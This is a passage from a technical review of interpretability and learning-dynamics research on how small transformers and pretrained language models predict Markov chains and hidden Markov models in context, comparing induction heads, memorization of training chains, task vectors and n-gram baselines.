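The models trained on the mixture took longer to converge, even when the comparison counts only the doubly stochastic sequences each model has seen. By the time a mixture model had seen 75,000 of these, it had also seen 25,000 others, so it was still behind despite more training in total. After convergence, the mixture models were slightly better on the original task.

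The early draft describes another experiment, with two-state Markov chains. The probability that the next state is 0 depends on whether the current state is 0 or 1. One of these two probabilities, chosen at random, is x, and the other is y. The value of x is uniformly random, and y lies within 0.2 of a target that ranges from x to 1 − x. A target of x makes the two rows of the transition matrix nearly equal, and a target of 1 − x makes the two states about equally common. Networks learned faster and without long plateaus when token frequencies carried little information, again when tested on the original distribution.

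The draft also proposes a mechanism, using a minimal model that has no softmax in the first layer and starts with all weights at the same non-zero value. The first gradient step favours attention to distance 0, the current token, and this preference falls off roughly quadratically with distance. A first layer that attends to distance 0, combined with a second layer that treats all tokens alike, is exactly the unigram solution. The first layer would therefore both lack a useful signal and move in the wrong direction while the second layer is still untrained.

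This mechanism depends on details that the published model changes. With a softmax in the first layer, the uniform part of the second layer has no effect on the distance scores, and if training starts from zero weights, those scores don't change in the first step. The argument therefore doesn't carry over even to Edelman and colleagues' later model, though they believed that something similar happens in real transformers.

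### What else changes with the data

The two-state experiment varies both how informative token frequencies are and how much there is to learn about transitions, which depends on λ, the difference between the two rows of the transition matrix. At the end of the scale where predicting from token frequencies is nearly optimal, λ² averages about 0.01, compared with about 0.33 at the other end and 0.17 for ordinary two-state chains. With λ² that small, networks have almost no transition signal to learn from, so they would learn slowly even if the unigram solution had no effect on training.

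The reduced transformer makes this concrete. Take symmetric two-state chains, which switch with the same uniformly drawn probability in both directions, and compare the two quantities behind the pushes:

| Two-state chains | F, for the previous-token head | I, for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rows drawn independently | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Symmetric | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Since I determines the speed of learning, the plateau should be about 2.5 times shorter on symmetric chains, even without interference from unigrams. Symmetric chains are also easier to learn because every transition provides evidence about both rows of the transition matrix.

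The mixture experiment is better designed, because both groups of models learn transitions from the same kind of chain. In the reduced transformer, chains with identical rows have F = 0 and I = 0, so they should not affect learning at leading order. If only the number of informative sequences mattered, the two groups would take equally long. The observed delay therefore supports the claim that unigram signal slows learning.

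Besides making unigrams useful, the added chains make an induction head slightly harmful. Their rows are identical, so every earlier token is evidence about the next one, but an induction head counts only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. With three states and 100 tokens, the expected error is about 0.03 nats for the bigram estimator and 0.01 for the unigram estimator. A quarter of the training data therefore favours uniform attention. Even this small effect could matter on the plateau, where training pushes the model only very weakly towards the induction head. The original task has no such conflict, because using transitions improves predictions on nearly every chain once the sequence is long enough.

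The Adam optimizer may add to the delay. The extra sequences produce their own gradients, and Adam's rescaling could make the weak signal from the other sequences relatively smaller. Some of the delay may also be due to chance, since the time of the second drop varies with the seed.

### Where the unigram solution helps

Both simplified models also contain some evidence against the idea that the unigram solution slows training. In the minimal model, Edelman and colleagues analyse the same kind of mixture, with doubly stochastic chains and chains with identical rows. They find that effectively all of the first step's gradient comes from the chains with identical rows, and effectively all of the second step's from the doubly stochastic ones. For a doubly stochastic chain, the bracket in the first formula is zero. The second layer's initial tendency towards matching therefore comes from the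 chains with identical rows, which are supposed to be a distraction.

Without those chains, the remaining signal is weaker, of order ln T instead of T. The draft's calculation for symmetric two-state chains suggests that this signal is cleaner, since to leading order it changes only the diagonal of the second layer. Whether training is faster with this signal than with the stronger, mixed one depends on the step sizes, so the minimal model doesn't predict that removing unigram signal speeds up training.

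In the reduced transformer, the direct push on δ comes from the first layer's contribution to the output. This contribution is one of three that produce token frequencies on the plateau. The finished induction head doesn't use it, but Gibson and colleagues remark that it provides the leading push towards attending to the previous token. Part of the unigram solution therefore helps to build the induction head that replaces it.

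However, this help is limited. When resampling removed the direct push on δ, δ still grew through its link with β. In the theory, β determines the pace, so losing the direct push shouldn't change how the length of the plateau depends on T. But the push on β also comes from a contribution that predicts token frequencies on the plateau. If a network gave that contribution no weight, it would get no first-order push to start matching.

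The mixture experiment supports the claim that adding sequences on which unigrams are optimal slows the learning of transitions. The experiments with altered data don't establish the separate claim that, on ordinary chains, the network would learn transitions sooner if it had no unigram solution to settle into. The reduced transformer gives some reason to doubt that claim.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

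A decisive experiment would vary how useful token frequencies are while keeping the push towards the induction head constant. Two-state chains allow this because λ and the stationary distribution π can vary separately within limits. For these chains, I is the average of 2 × π(0) × π(1) × λ².

One training set could consist of chains in which both states are equally common, with λ drawn uniformly between −0.45 and 0.45. In the other, each chain would spend two thirds of its time in one state, chosen at random for each sequence, and the range of λ would be about 6% wider. The two sets then have the same I, and their values of F differ by about an eighth. Using token frequencies gives no improvement over a uniform guess in the first set, but an improvement of up to 0.057 nats in the second. Neither set contains a special group of chains on which matching is harmful.

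Networks would train on each set with plain gradient descent and many seeds. The comparison would use the number of steps until the first layer gives most of its attention to the previous token. The loss curve is a poorer measure because it has no drop to the unigram level in the first set. If the second set takes clearly longer, a useful unigram solution delays the induction head. Equal times would suggest that the earlier speed-ups came from stronger transition signals or from conflicts within the mixture. A shorter time in the second set would mean the unigram solution helps on balance.

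A second intervention could measure the help directly by blocking the gradient that reaches δ through the first layer's direct contribution, while training on ordinary chains and leaving the predictions unchanged. If the plateau lengthened, the increase would show how much training time this part of the unigram solution saves. Gibson and colleagues already use a similar technique to study competition with memorization, reweighting the gradient on previous-token attention.

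## Memorizing a finite set of chains or estimating transitions from the context

A network trained on K fixed chains can either count the transitions in each sequence or memorize the chains and identify which one produced the sequence. The method it learns depends on K, training length and network size, and many networks switch from counting to memorizing partway through training.

### Four strategies

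Both approaches can work from token frequencies or from transitions, so there are four strategies. The two estimating strategies are the unigram and bigram estimators with pseudo-counts. The two memorizing strategies apply Bayes' rule to the stored chains. Each chain gets a weight proportional to its share of the training data times the probability it gives to the context, and the prediction is

P(next token is j) = sum over chains of (weight of the chain) × (probability of j after the current token in that chain).

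The bigram version computes the probability of the context from its transitions. The unigram version treats the tokens as independent draws from the chain's stationary distribution, so it ignores their order when identifying the chain. It still uses the current token to look up a row in the stored matrices to predict the next token.

Suppose there are two equally common training chains with states 0 and 1. The first switches state with probability 0.2 from either state. The second moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.6. After the sequence 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0, the strategies give these probabilities that the next state is 1:

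| | From token frequencies | From transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Memorizing | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Each state occurs four times, which fits both chains about equally well, so the unigram memorizing strategy gives their predictions nearly equal weight. The transitions make the second chain almost a thousand times as likely as the first, but that confidence is justified only if one of the two chains produced the sequence. On a long sequence of fair coin tosses, the bigram memorizing strategy would settle on the first chain and predict a switch with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5.

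Park and colleagues call memorizing "retrieval" and estimating "inference". Like Gibson and colleagues, they compare two-layer transformers with these four predictors, mostly on ten-state chains whose transition matrices have uniformly drawn rows.

### Why recognition needs less context

To recognize a chain, a network only needs enough evidence to single it out from K candidates. This amount grows only as ln K, which is 4.9 nats for 128 chains. With ten states, each transition provides on average 0.9 nats of evidence for the true chain over any particular wrong one. Some wrong chains resemble the true one, but a few dozen transitions should rule out nearly all of them.

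Estimating the transitions from the context requires determining 90 free probabilities. The expected error falls only in inverse proportion to the sequence length, to about 0.045 nats after 1,000 tokens and 0.0045 after 10,000.

Token frequencies identify a chain much more slowly than transitions do. The stationary distributions of random ten-state chains are fairly close to uniform, so by a rough estimate each token provides only 0.08 nats of evidence.

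Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses of the ideal predictors for 128 chains, and their results agree with these estimates. The bigram memorizing strategy approaches its final loss after about 100 tokens, and the unigram memorizing strategy after about 1,000. The bigram estimator catches up only after about 10,000. At a fixed length of 256 tokens, the unigram memorizing strategy gets worse as K increases and eventually does worse than the bigram estimator.

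The bigram memorizing strategy has a much larger margin over counting. Compared with a predictor that knows the matrix, its loss over the whole sequence is higher by at most ln K nats when the sequence comes from one of K equally common chains, or about 7 nats for 1,000 chains. The bigram estimator's loss is higher by roughly 50 nats over 256 tokens. In principle, memorizing therefore predicts the training data better than counting for any K that a network could realistically store. If a trained network counts anyway, either training has not yet reached the memorizing solution or the network lacks the capacity for it.

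### The order in which strategies appear

Park and colleagues trained networks for about 108,000 steps and tested them mainly on contexts of 400 tokens. They shuffled the input to detect whether a network used transitions. To detect memorization, they gave the network sequences from a new chain, collected its predictions into a matrix, and compared that matrix with the nearest training chain and with the nearest chain in an equally large random set. A network that only uses counts from the context should be about equally close to both sets.

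Together, the two tests divide the combinations of K and training time into four regions, which they call algorithmic phases. Three values of K show the main sequences:

| Training chains | Strategies, in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| 4 | unigram estimating, unigram memorizing, bigram memorizing |
| 64 | unigram estimating, bigram estimating, bigram memorizing |
| 2,048 | unigram estimating, bigram estimating |

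After 839 steps, the error on new chains drops abruptly once the number of training chains reaches about 64. Above that number, networks predict new chains almost as well as training chains. The induction head forms after about 600 steps in all these networks, so more chains do not make it form sooner. They seem to let the head form before the network comes to rely on memorization.

The order also depends on the input encoding. When Park and colleagues replaced their rotary positional encoding, which represents relative distances, with a learned vector for each position, networks stayed longer in the unigram memorizing phase and needed 256 chains instead of 64 to show bigram estimation. When each token encoded the latest transition as well as the current state, the unigram memorizing phase disappeared, because the network no longer needed a previous-token head to use transitions.

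### Network outputs as a weighted mix

Dividing the diagram into phases hides gradual changes and mixtures, so Park and colleagues also fitted each network's output as a weighted average of the four predictors. They chose non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimize the squared error on sequences from the training chains. The remaining error was about 0.001 in most conditions and rose to about 0.005 near the boundaries between phases.

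A good fit with four adjustable weights could be accidental, so they repeated the fit with four arbitrary predictors, including one that always chose the same token. The phases disappeared. When they combined the arbitrary predictors with the original four, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight.

A stricter test used the weights fitted on training chains to predict the same network's error on new chains. The predicted error followed the actual error during training, including sudden drops and later increases, but was consistently slightly too high. Park and colleagues suggest that a network might rely more on stored chains when a sequence resembles its training data, which fixed weights can't represent.

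### Generalization that appears and later fades

With 128 training chains, the error on both new and training chains drops after about 600 steps, when the induction head forms. The error on training chains then keeps falling slowly, while the error on new chains starts to rise. Researchers had observed this kind of temporary generalization in other in-context learning tasks.

In the weighted mix for 64 chains, the bigram estimating strategy dominates at first, but after about 1,000 steps the bigram memorizing strategy gradually replaces it. Training favours memorizing because it predicts the training chains better. The training loss doesn't show this change, since it falls throughout.

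The attention patterns fit this explanation. At step 855, in a single-head network trained on 64 chains, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. After about 110,000 steps, the first layer still attended to the previous token and partly to the current one, but the second layer attended almost evenly to the whole sequence, so the induction head's matching step had disappeared.

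Park and colleagues also looked for stored matrices in the last MLP. They converted the output vector of each neuron into a distribution over next tokens and searched for the neuron closest to a given row of a transition matrix. The average KL divergences were:

| Training chains | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

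With four training chains, single neurons matched the training rows much better than other rows. With 64 chains the difference was small, but this is weak evidence either way because a network can spread one row over several neurons. Combining the most active neurons reconstructed the rows, and more training chains required more neurons.

Memorization can also make predictions worse as the context grows. After long training on 16 chains, the error on new chains first rises with context length and then falls. The rise may occur because a longer context helps the network find the closest stored chain, and predicting from that chain can be worse than not choosing one.

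With ten states, a uniform guess is on average 0.37 nats from a row of a new chain's transition matrix, while a random training chain is 0.9 nats away. Even the closest of 16 training chains is roughly 0.6 to 0.7 nats away. When the context is short, the weights on the training chains are spread over many of them, and their average is close to uniform. As the context grows, the weights concentrate on a single chain and the prediction gets worse. It later improves because the network shifts towards unigram estimation on long contexts.

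### A task vector instead of an induction head

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit that replaces the induction head by removing connections one at a time. The bigram memorizing strategy works as follows:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous token, as in an induction head.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
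4. The second MLP combines the average with the current token and produces the prediction.

They call the average a task vector because it identifies the chain, and predicting each chain is a separate task. The second layer attends evenly because it doesn't search for earlier occurrences of the current token.

The first MLP is essential here, although an induction head can work without one. If the vector for a pair were the sum of a vector for the first token and a vector for the second, the pairs A A and B B would have the same average as A B and B A, since both sets contain each token once in each place. Averaging would then erase the difference between a chain that repeats tokens and one that alternates. An MLP is nonlinear, so it can prevent this by giving each pair its own vector.

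Gibson and colleagues tested whether the task vector determines the prediction, using a network trained on 128 chains. They ran the network on a sequence from one chain, X, and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain, Y, and replaced that layer's output with the saved one. The network still used the current token of the sequence from Y, but it predicted the next token from that token's row in X's transition matrix.

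This intervention is much stronger evidence than an attention map because it shows that the second MLP identifies the chain from the pooled vector, even when the rest of the sequence points to a different chain. A similar swap worked on a network in the unigram memorizing phase, where the first attention layer produces the task vector by averaging single tokens.

Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the task vector contains about the chain. During training, the estimate approached the maximum, which is log₂ K bits for K chains, or 7 bits for 128 chains. The estimate assumes that the vectors for each chain follow a Gaussian distribution. They left the 64-chain network out of the plot because its estimate fell late in training, a drop they attribute to the estimation method.

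A task vector doesn't always indicate memorization. In a simplified network without an induction head, a task vector of about V² dimensions was large enough to hold all the transition frequencies observed in the context. When trained on enough chains, this network matched the bigram estimator on both training and new chains. The second MLP then selects the right row from a table of these frequencies instead of retrieving a row stored in its weights.

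### Near 94 chains, an early lead decides

Gibson and colleagues found that their networks form an induction head at some point during training only if K is above about 94. The change is abrupt. When they trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds, nearly all either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

They explain this split with a network that contains two developing circuits and mixes their predictions:

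prediction = θ × (prediction of circuit a) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of circuit b).

Training raises θ when circuit a gives the actual next token a higher probability than circuit b does. The gradient for circuit a contains the factor θ, and circuit b's contains 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.9 circuit b receives only a tenth of its full learning signal. If θ adjusts faster than the circuits develop, a small early lead can grow into a large one, even if the trailing circuit would eventually predict better.

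Memorization takes longer as the number of training chains, K, increases, while the time an induction head takes to form depends on the sequence length and hardly at all on K. When K is below the threshold, the unigram memorizing strategy develops first and suppresses the induction head. Above the threshold, the induction head forms first, but it may dominate only temporarily because bigram memorization can still reduce the training loss later.

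Two interventions support this explanation. First, Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous token to a tenth of its normal size and trained the networks ten times as long. The smaller gradient does not change what a network with given weights predicts, but it slowed the formation of the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold. They also gave the first MLP a learned vector that identified the true chain. This sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold.

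The gradient intervention gives clearer evidence than revealing the chain, because it doesn't change the data, the architecture or the loss that each strategy can reach. The shift it causes must therefore come from the course of training. It also slows bigram memorization, which uses the same attention to the previous token, but the competing strategy at this stage is unigram memorization, which doesn't use that attention. Revealing the chain makes memorization both faster and more accurate, because the network no longer has to recognize the chain. The added accuracy may account for part of the much larger shift this intervention causes.

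### An upper limit near 5,000 to 7,000 chains

Above about 94 chains, networks first count transitions and later start to memorize, and this takes longer as K increases. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the bigram estimator. They found that it grew approximately as

1 / (K₂ − K)², with K₂ at about 7,000.

If we ignore an offset in the fit, this makes the delay four times as long at 4,000 chains, and 36 times as long at 6,000, as it is at 1,000. The delay becomes infinite at K₂, so the network would never switch.

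A second estimate comes from counting the chains on which a network beat the bigram estimator by more than 0.001 nats, a margin that allows for chance. Networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorized only some of them, and the memorized share declined steadily as the number of chains grew. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

Their main series of training runs ended at 1,024 chains, well below both figures. The second figure also required extrapolating each network's progress to the end of training before drawing the line across values of K. The two results are close enough to suggest a limit of several thousand chains, but they don't establish its exact value or the exponent of 2.

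A limit of this size is plausible for such a small network. The described architecture has about 90,000 weights, while 7,000 ten-state chains have 630,000 free probabilities, or seven per weight. The network could store some chains roughly and still beat the bigram estimator, but it could not store all of them accurately.

Experiments on the simplified network with a task vector show where the bottleneck may be. Gibson and colleagues gave its first MLP direct access to neighbouring pairs and replaced the second attention layer with a plain average. Adding a hidden layer to the second MLP, which recalls the matrices, raised the limit from roughly 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding one to the first MLP had almost no effect. The limit also grew rapidly with the dimension of the task vector.

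However, the second MLP in the full transformer has one hidden layer. At that depth, the simplified network would suggest a limit well below 5,000 chains. The simplified network is therefore more useful for showing which parts restrict memorization than for predicting the actual threshold.

### Larger models and larger training sets

Model size affects memorization and estimation in different ways. When Park and colleagues made their networks four times as wide, the number of chains needed for bigram estimation to appear rose from 64 to 1,024. Narrower MLPs lowered it to 32, while a network with wider MLPs trained on 64 chains never showed bigram estimation. The number of attention heads made little difference. These results fit the circuit that Gibson and colleagues found, in which MLPs store and recall the transition matrices.

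The comparison across widths holds total computation fixed, so wider networks train for fewer steps. When Park and colleagues instead trained all networks for 10,000 steps, larger models seemed better at generalizing to new chains. They attribute this to larger models learning faster, so that 10,000 steps is too few for the small networks.

Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, varied both the model and the training set. They used 30 states, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and sequences of 1,000 tokens. Their networks had between 8 and 512 dimensions and trained on between 1 and 10,000 chains. There were three outcomes:

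| Training chains | Network | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| few | especially large | poor, with a low training loss |
| many | up to 32 dimensions | poor, with a high training loss |
| many | larger | good, with an induction head |

The small networks could neither store so many matrices nor learn to count transitions. A width of about 32 is also roughly what a network needs to give 30 states separate directions, so the failure may come from how the network represents the states as well as from a lack of memory.

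Lepage and colleagues stopped training after 10,000 steps, so some of the networks that generalized might have memorized their chains later, as in the longer experiments of Park and Gibson. The third outcome that Lepage and colleagues report therefore shows which networks can learn to count, but not whether those networks would keep counting with more training.

They also got a network to generalize from a single chain by randomly relabelling the 30 states for each sequence, so the same matrix could appear in 30! (about 3 × 10³²) different forms. The network did about as well on new chains as one trained on a fresh matrix for every sequence. The relabelled matrices all contain the same probabilities, rearranged, which an ideal predictor could exploit. The good results on new chains suggest that the network relied on this very little.

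The number of states matters too. Park and colleagues found that networks trained on two-state chains almost never reached the bigram-estimating phase, even with 2,048 chains. They point out that such small matrices are easy to store. Each chain also has only two free parameters, so 2,048 random chains cover the whole range quite densely. A new chain is usually within about 0.01 of a stored one, so memorizing and estimating give almost the same predictions.

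### Chains from a different prior

If a network counts transitions, it should be able to predict chains unlike those in its training set. Park and colleagues tested this with the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which random ten-state chains are very unlikely to produce. They had networks continue it by always choosing the most likely next token. A network in the bigram-estimating phase continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After further training, it switched to memorizing. It then followed the training chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one third.

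This test is hard to pass by memorization but easy to pass by counting. After 400 tokens, each of the three states has occurred about 133 times, so even the add-one bigram estimator gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.94. A network could pass with quite inaccurate probabilities, because the score depends only on which token it considers most likely.

Lepage and colleagues measured probabilities instead. They trained networks at alpha = 0.1 and tested them on chains drawn with other values. Networks with ordinary learned token vectors did very well near the training value, but their error rose considerably as alpha increased.

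Part of this increase would occur even in a network that counted perfectly. The best predictor for the training prior adds 0.1 to each count, a total of 3 for 30 states. After about 33 visits to a state, these pseudo-counts make up 8% of the estimate. At alpha = 1 they should make up 48%, so a predictor that kept the training value would rely far too heavily on the observed frequencies. The reference estimator incorporates the Dirichlet prior. Comparing the network with a second estimator that always adds 0.1 would separate the effect of the wrong prior from a failure to count.

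Networks with learned vectors also did worse on chains with fewer states than in training, and they had no vectors for states beyond those in training. To remove this limitation, Lepage and colleagues assigned random, mutually orthogonal vectors to the states in each sequence. The network could then learn nothing about any particular state, so it had to compare vectors to find matches.

At first, induction heads no longer formed, possibly because combining the current and previous tokens in the same vector destroyed information needed to tell the states apart. Adding an equal number of empty dimensions, along with more layers, heads and training steps, produced networks that closely followed the counting estimator, with slightly lower accuracy, even on chains with more than twice as many states as in training. These networks were slightly worse than ordinary ones near the training value of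 alpha, but their error grew less at larger values.

### Competition, capacity or a rational trade-off

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these changes without referring to circuits. They treat training as if it were Bayesian inference over two strategies, memorizing and estimating. In their account, a network's output is an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by each strategy's probability given the training data so far. Simpler strategies start with more weight, but with more data the strategy with the lower loss gains weight. They report that this account predicts transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

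In a simplified version, the logarithm of the odds for memorizing over estimating is

(training sequences seen) × (loss advantage of memorizing per sequence) − (extra complexity of memorizing).

At first the complexity term dominates, and the network estimates transitions from the context. Generalization fades when the accumulated advantage of memorizing equals its extra complexity and the network switches to memorizing. More chains make memorizing more complex and delay the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that this delay grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks (here, chains), and they confirm it in experiments.

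This account explains the general pattern with few assumptions, but it does not easily explain the threshold near 94 chains. Slowing the gradient for the induction head doubles the threshold, even though it changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the final strategies. At 94 chains, different seeds also lead to different strategies, whereas a single set of odds would give every network the same mixture. Complexity could be defined to include difficulty of learning, but the account would then depend on the speed of training, much like the competition between circuits.

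For the upper threshold, the trade-off and capacity explanations make different predictions. If the extra complexity is proportional to K, and memorizing saves about 50 − ln K nats per 256-token sequence, the simplified trade-off gives these delays relative to 1,000 chains:

| Training chains | Simplified trade-off | Capacity limit at 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4.1 times | 4 times |
| 6,000 | 6.3 times | 36 times |
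| 8,000 | 8.4 times | never switches |

The two are almost indistinguishable up to 4,000 chains, which is beyond the range of the main experiments. Runs with 6,000 or 8,000 chains would tell them apart. If the delay became extremely long, making the second MLP larger should shorten it by raising the limit on storage.

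## Pretrained language models given random Markov sequences

Pretrained language models learn from text and code, so they can't have memorized a transition matrix that researchers have just drawn at random. To test whether a model can estimate the matrix, researchers generate a sequence from it, write each state as an ordinary token such as a letter or digit, and give the model the sequence without further training. They then compare the model's next-token probabilities with the true row of the matrix and with the n-gram estimators, as they do for small transformers.

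*LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) reported an early test of this kind, using ten random four-state chains. The loss fell quickly as the sequence grew, and the same held for larger matrices and for LLaMA-70b. A falling loss doesn't show which statistics a model uses, because a model can lower its loss by using token frequencies alone. In an appendix to their study of small transformers, Park and colleagues compared pretrained models with the n-gram estimators. A group at Cornell University has since run larger tests on hidden Markov models, in which the visible tokens only partly reveal the state. Dai, Gao and colleagues reported these tests in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026).

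### Separators, symbols and the rest of the vocabulary

Tokenizers may merge neighbouring digits into one token, so Park and colleagues put a comma between states. In the sequence A, B, A, C, A, B, B, A, with a comma at the end, the current token is the final comma. A head that matches only the current token averages everything that followed earlier commas, which gives the state frequencies of 3/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 1/7 for C. To get the bigram estimate of 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, the model has to match both the comma and the A before it, because the order-1 chain over states has become an order-2 chain over tokens. Soft context matching, as D'Angelo and colleagues describe it, would then give a prediction between the unigram and bigram estimators.

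Pretrained models also give some probability to tokens that don't stand for any state, such as a line break. Park and colleagues keep only the probabilities of the state tokens, and Dai and colleagues did the same in 2026, rescaling them to sum to 1. If a model puts 80% of its probability on the states, rescaling lowers its loss by about 0.22 nats. Rescaling makes sense for testing whether the model knows the transitions, but it hides how long the model takes to work out which tokens can occur.

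The choice of symbols matters less. In 2025, Dai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the same sequences written as letters, as digits and as symbols such as ! and @. All three versions reached similar accuracy, and letters reached it slightly sooner when transitions were very random. But when transitions were nearly deterministic, letters did much worse in short contexts. Dai and colleagues suspect this is because developers filter out text with long repetitions such as AAAAA before training, leaving few examples in the training data.

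The rows of the chain's transition matrix should also not be close to uniform, because all the estimators then nearly agree, or close to deterministic, because copying then does about as well as counting. Accuracy can also mislead, because a model can rank the right token first while giving it far too low a probability. Dai and colleagues therefore also report the Hellinger distance, which compares whole distributions and ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they share no outcomes.

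### Llama-3.1 on ten-state chains

Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on ten-state Markov chains, drawing the rows of each transition matrix uniformly. They wrote the states as the digits 0 to 9 and collected predictions from 300 sequences. The test context was usually 400 states long. One prompt didn't mention Markov chains, a second said that the process was Markovian, and a third added that the next state depends only on the current one.

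With the plain prompt, the models' errors fell between those of the unigram and bigram estimators, and larger models did better. Park and colleagues plot the errors but don't give numbers. By a rough calculation, after 400 states the unigram estimator is about 0.34 nats from the true row and the add-one bigram estimator about 0.08, so a model between them could have learned almost nothing about the transitions or almost everything.

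These figures are KL divergences with the true row first, as in the rest of this account. Park and colleagues put the prediction first, which penalizes a model more for giving probability to transitions that almost never happen. A uniform guess on ten states has a divergence of 0.37 nats in one direction and 0.53 in the other, so readers can't compare errors across papers without checking the direction.

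The 70-billion-parameter model did clearly better when the prompt described the process. Its result with the plain prompt therefore partly reflects how it interpreted the task, as well as how well it can estimate transitions. The differences between model sizes could also reflect both factors.

### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state follows a Markov chain, and each state emits a visible token according to its own probabilities. If every state always emits its own distinct token, the visible sequence is an ordinary Markov chain. Otherwise, older tokens carry information about the current state, and in general no fixed number of recent tokens is enough for the best prediction.

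Suppose there are two hidden states, each of which persists with probability 0.95. The first emits A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and the second does the reverse. After a single B, the probability that A comes next is 0.43. After A A A B it is 0.58, because the three A's suggest that the hidden state is still the first one. A perfect bigram predictor would give 0.43 in both cases.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 such processes, with between 2 and 64 hidden states and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They counted a model as having converged when its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the Viterbi algorithm's and at least 95% of it. That algorithm is given the true parameters and finds the most likely path of hidden states. Models converged reliably when the process was fairly predictable and mixed quickly, meaning that the current hidden state soon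 lost its influence. The second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, λ₂, measures how slowly this influence fades. At λ₂ = 0.5, less than 0.1% of it remains after ten steps, while at 0.99 more than a third remains after a hundred. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) derives an error bound for ordinary Markov chains that also depends on mixing time, and tests the resulting scaling laws on popular models.

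The best prediction averages over the hidden states, so Viterbi accuracy isn't quite the theoretical optimum, as Dai and colleagues call it. Their Viterbi predictor uses only the final state of one path. In the example, it would give A a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.58. It still ranks A first, so the difference affects accuracy less than it affects measures that use the whole distribution. In their 2026 paper, they replace the Viterbi predictor with the exact calculation.

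With 16 hidden states, Qwen2.5-7B was still below the Viterbi level after 2,048 tokens when transitions were close to maximally random or when λ₂ was 0.95. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because any model that has to estimate the parameters does worse than one that knows them. For a visible 16-state chain with uniformly drawn rows, even the add-one bigram estimator would be about 0.05 nats from the true row at that length.

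At the same relative entropy, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy improved at about the same rate with 4, 8 and 16 states, which is hard to explain by counting alone. Each of 16 equally common states appears only a quarter as often as each of 4, so an estimator based on counts should need longer sequences. Accuracy may not reveal this difference, because a model can predict the most likely next state well before it can estimate the probabilities accurately.

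### Which predictor the models resemble

In a representative case with eight hidden states and eight tokens, Qwen2.5-7B predicted better than n-gram estimators with n from 1 to 4. The bigram estimator was the best of these, and the trigram estimator improved more slowly because its counts were sparser. But the estimators guessed uniformly when a context was new instead of falling back on a shorter one, which made them weaker baselines. Beating them doesn't show that the model does more than a well-smoothed mixture of n-grams would.

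The 2026 study uses stronger baselines. Dai and colleagues ran 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 processes with four hidden states, at contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. One baseline, a linear predictor, predicts the next token by adding separate contributions from each of a few recent tokens. With four possible tokens and a window of four, it has 64 weights to fit, while a table with a row for every combination has 1,024 entries. Like soft context matching, it can use a context even when only part of it has appeared before. A second baseline, the spectral method, uses the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples to keep a running estimate of the hidden state.

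No single baseline matched the models on every process and at every length. Dai and colleagues examined two contrasting processes in detail:

| Test | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-state Markov chains, Llama-3.1 (Park and colleagues) | 400 states by default | model between the unigram and bigram estimators |
| Slow hidden chain, noisy tokens (λ₂ = 0.9), Dai and colleagues, 2026 | 64 tokens | model matches the linear predictor |
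| Same process | 4,096 tokens | bigram and spectral predictors still behind |
| Fast hidden chain, clear tokens (λ₂ = 0.5), Dai and colleagues, 2026 | 1,024 tokens | bigram, linear and spectral predictors all match the optimum |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that a pretrained model uses more than bigram counts. Both use a process in which the last token predicts the next one poorly, so a bigram predictor couldn't have done well. In the last row, the three baselines agree by 1,024 tokens, and a model that predicts well must agree with all of them.

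These results don't show that pretrained models pass through stages as the context gets longer, like the stages small transformers pass through during training. For ordinary Markov chains, they don't establish how many tokens a pretrained model needs before it moves from unigram to bigram predictions. An experiment to measure this would need short contexts, sequences without separators, and a smoothed mixture of n-grams among its baselines.

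Model size has a modest effect in the hidden Markov tests. In the 2025 tests, seven Qwen and Llama models performed similarly, except that the smallest in each family did worse, mainly on processes that mixed quickly. In the 2026 tests, models of different sizes again approached the optimum in a similar way, though OLMo-2-1B did poorly. Llama-3.1 improved steadily from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but that result covers only one model family and one kind of chain.

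### Newer models and generated continuations

The models in these probability comparisons are either small or, like Llama-3.1, from 2024. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but mostly asked them to name a rule or write out a continuation. In the main experiments, two players play rock-paper-scissors, and some players choose each move by a fixed rule based on previous rounds.

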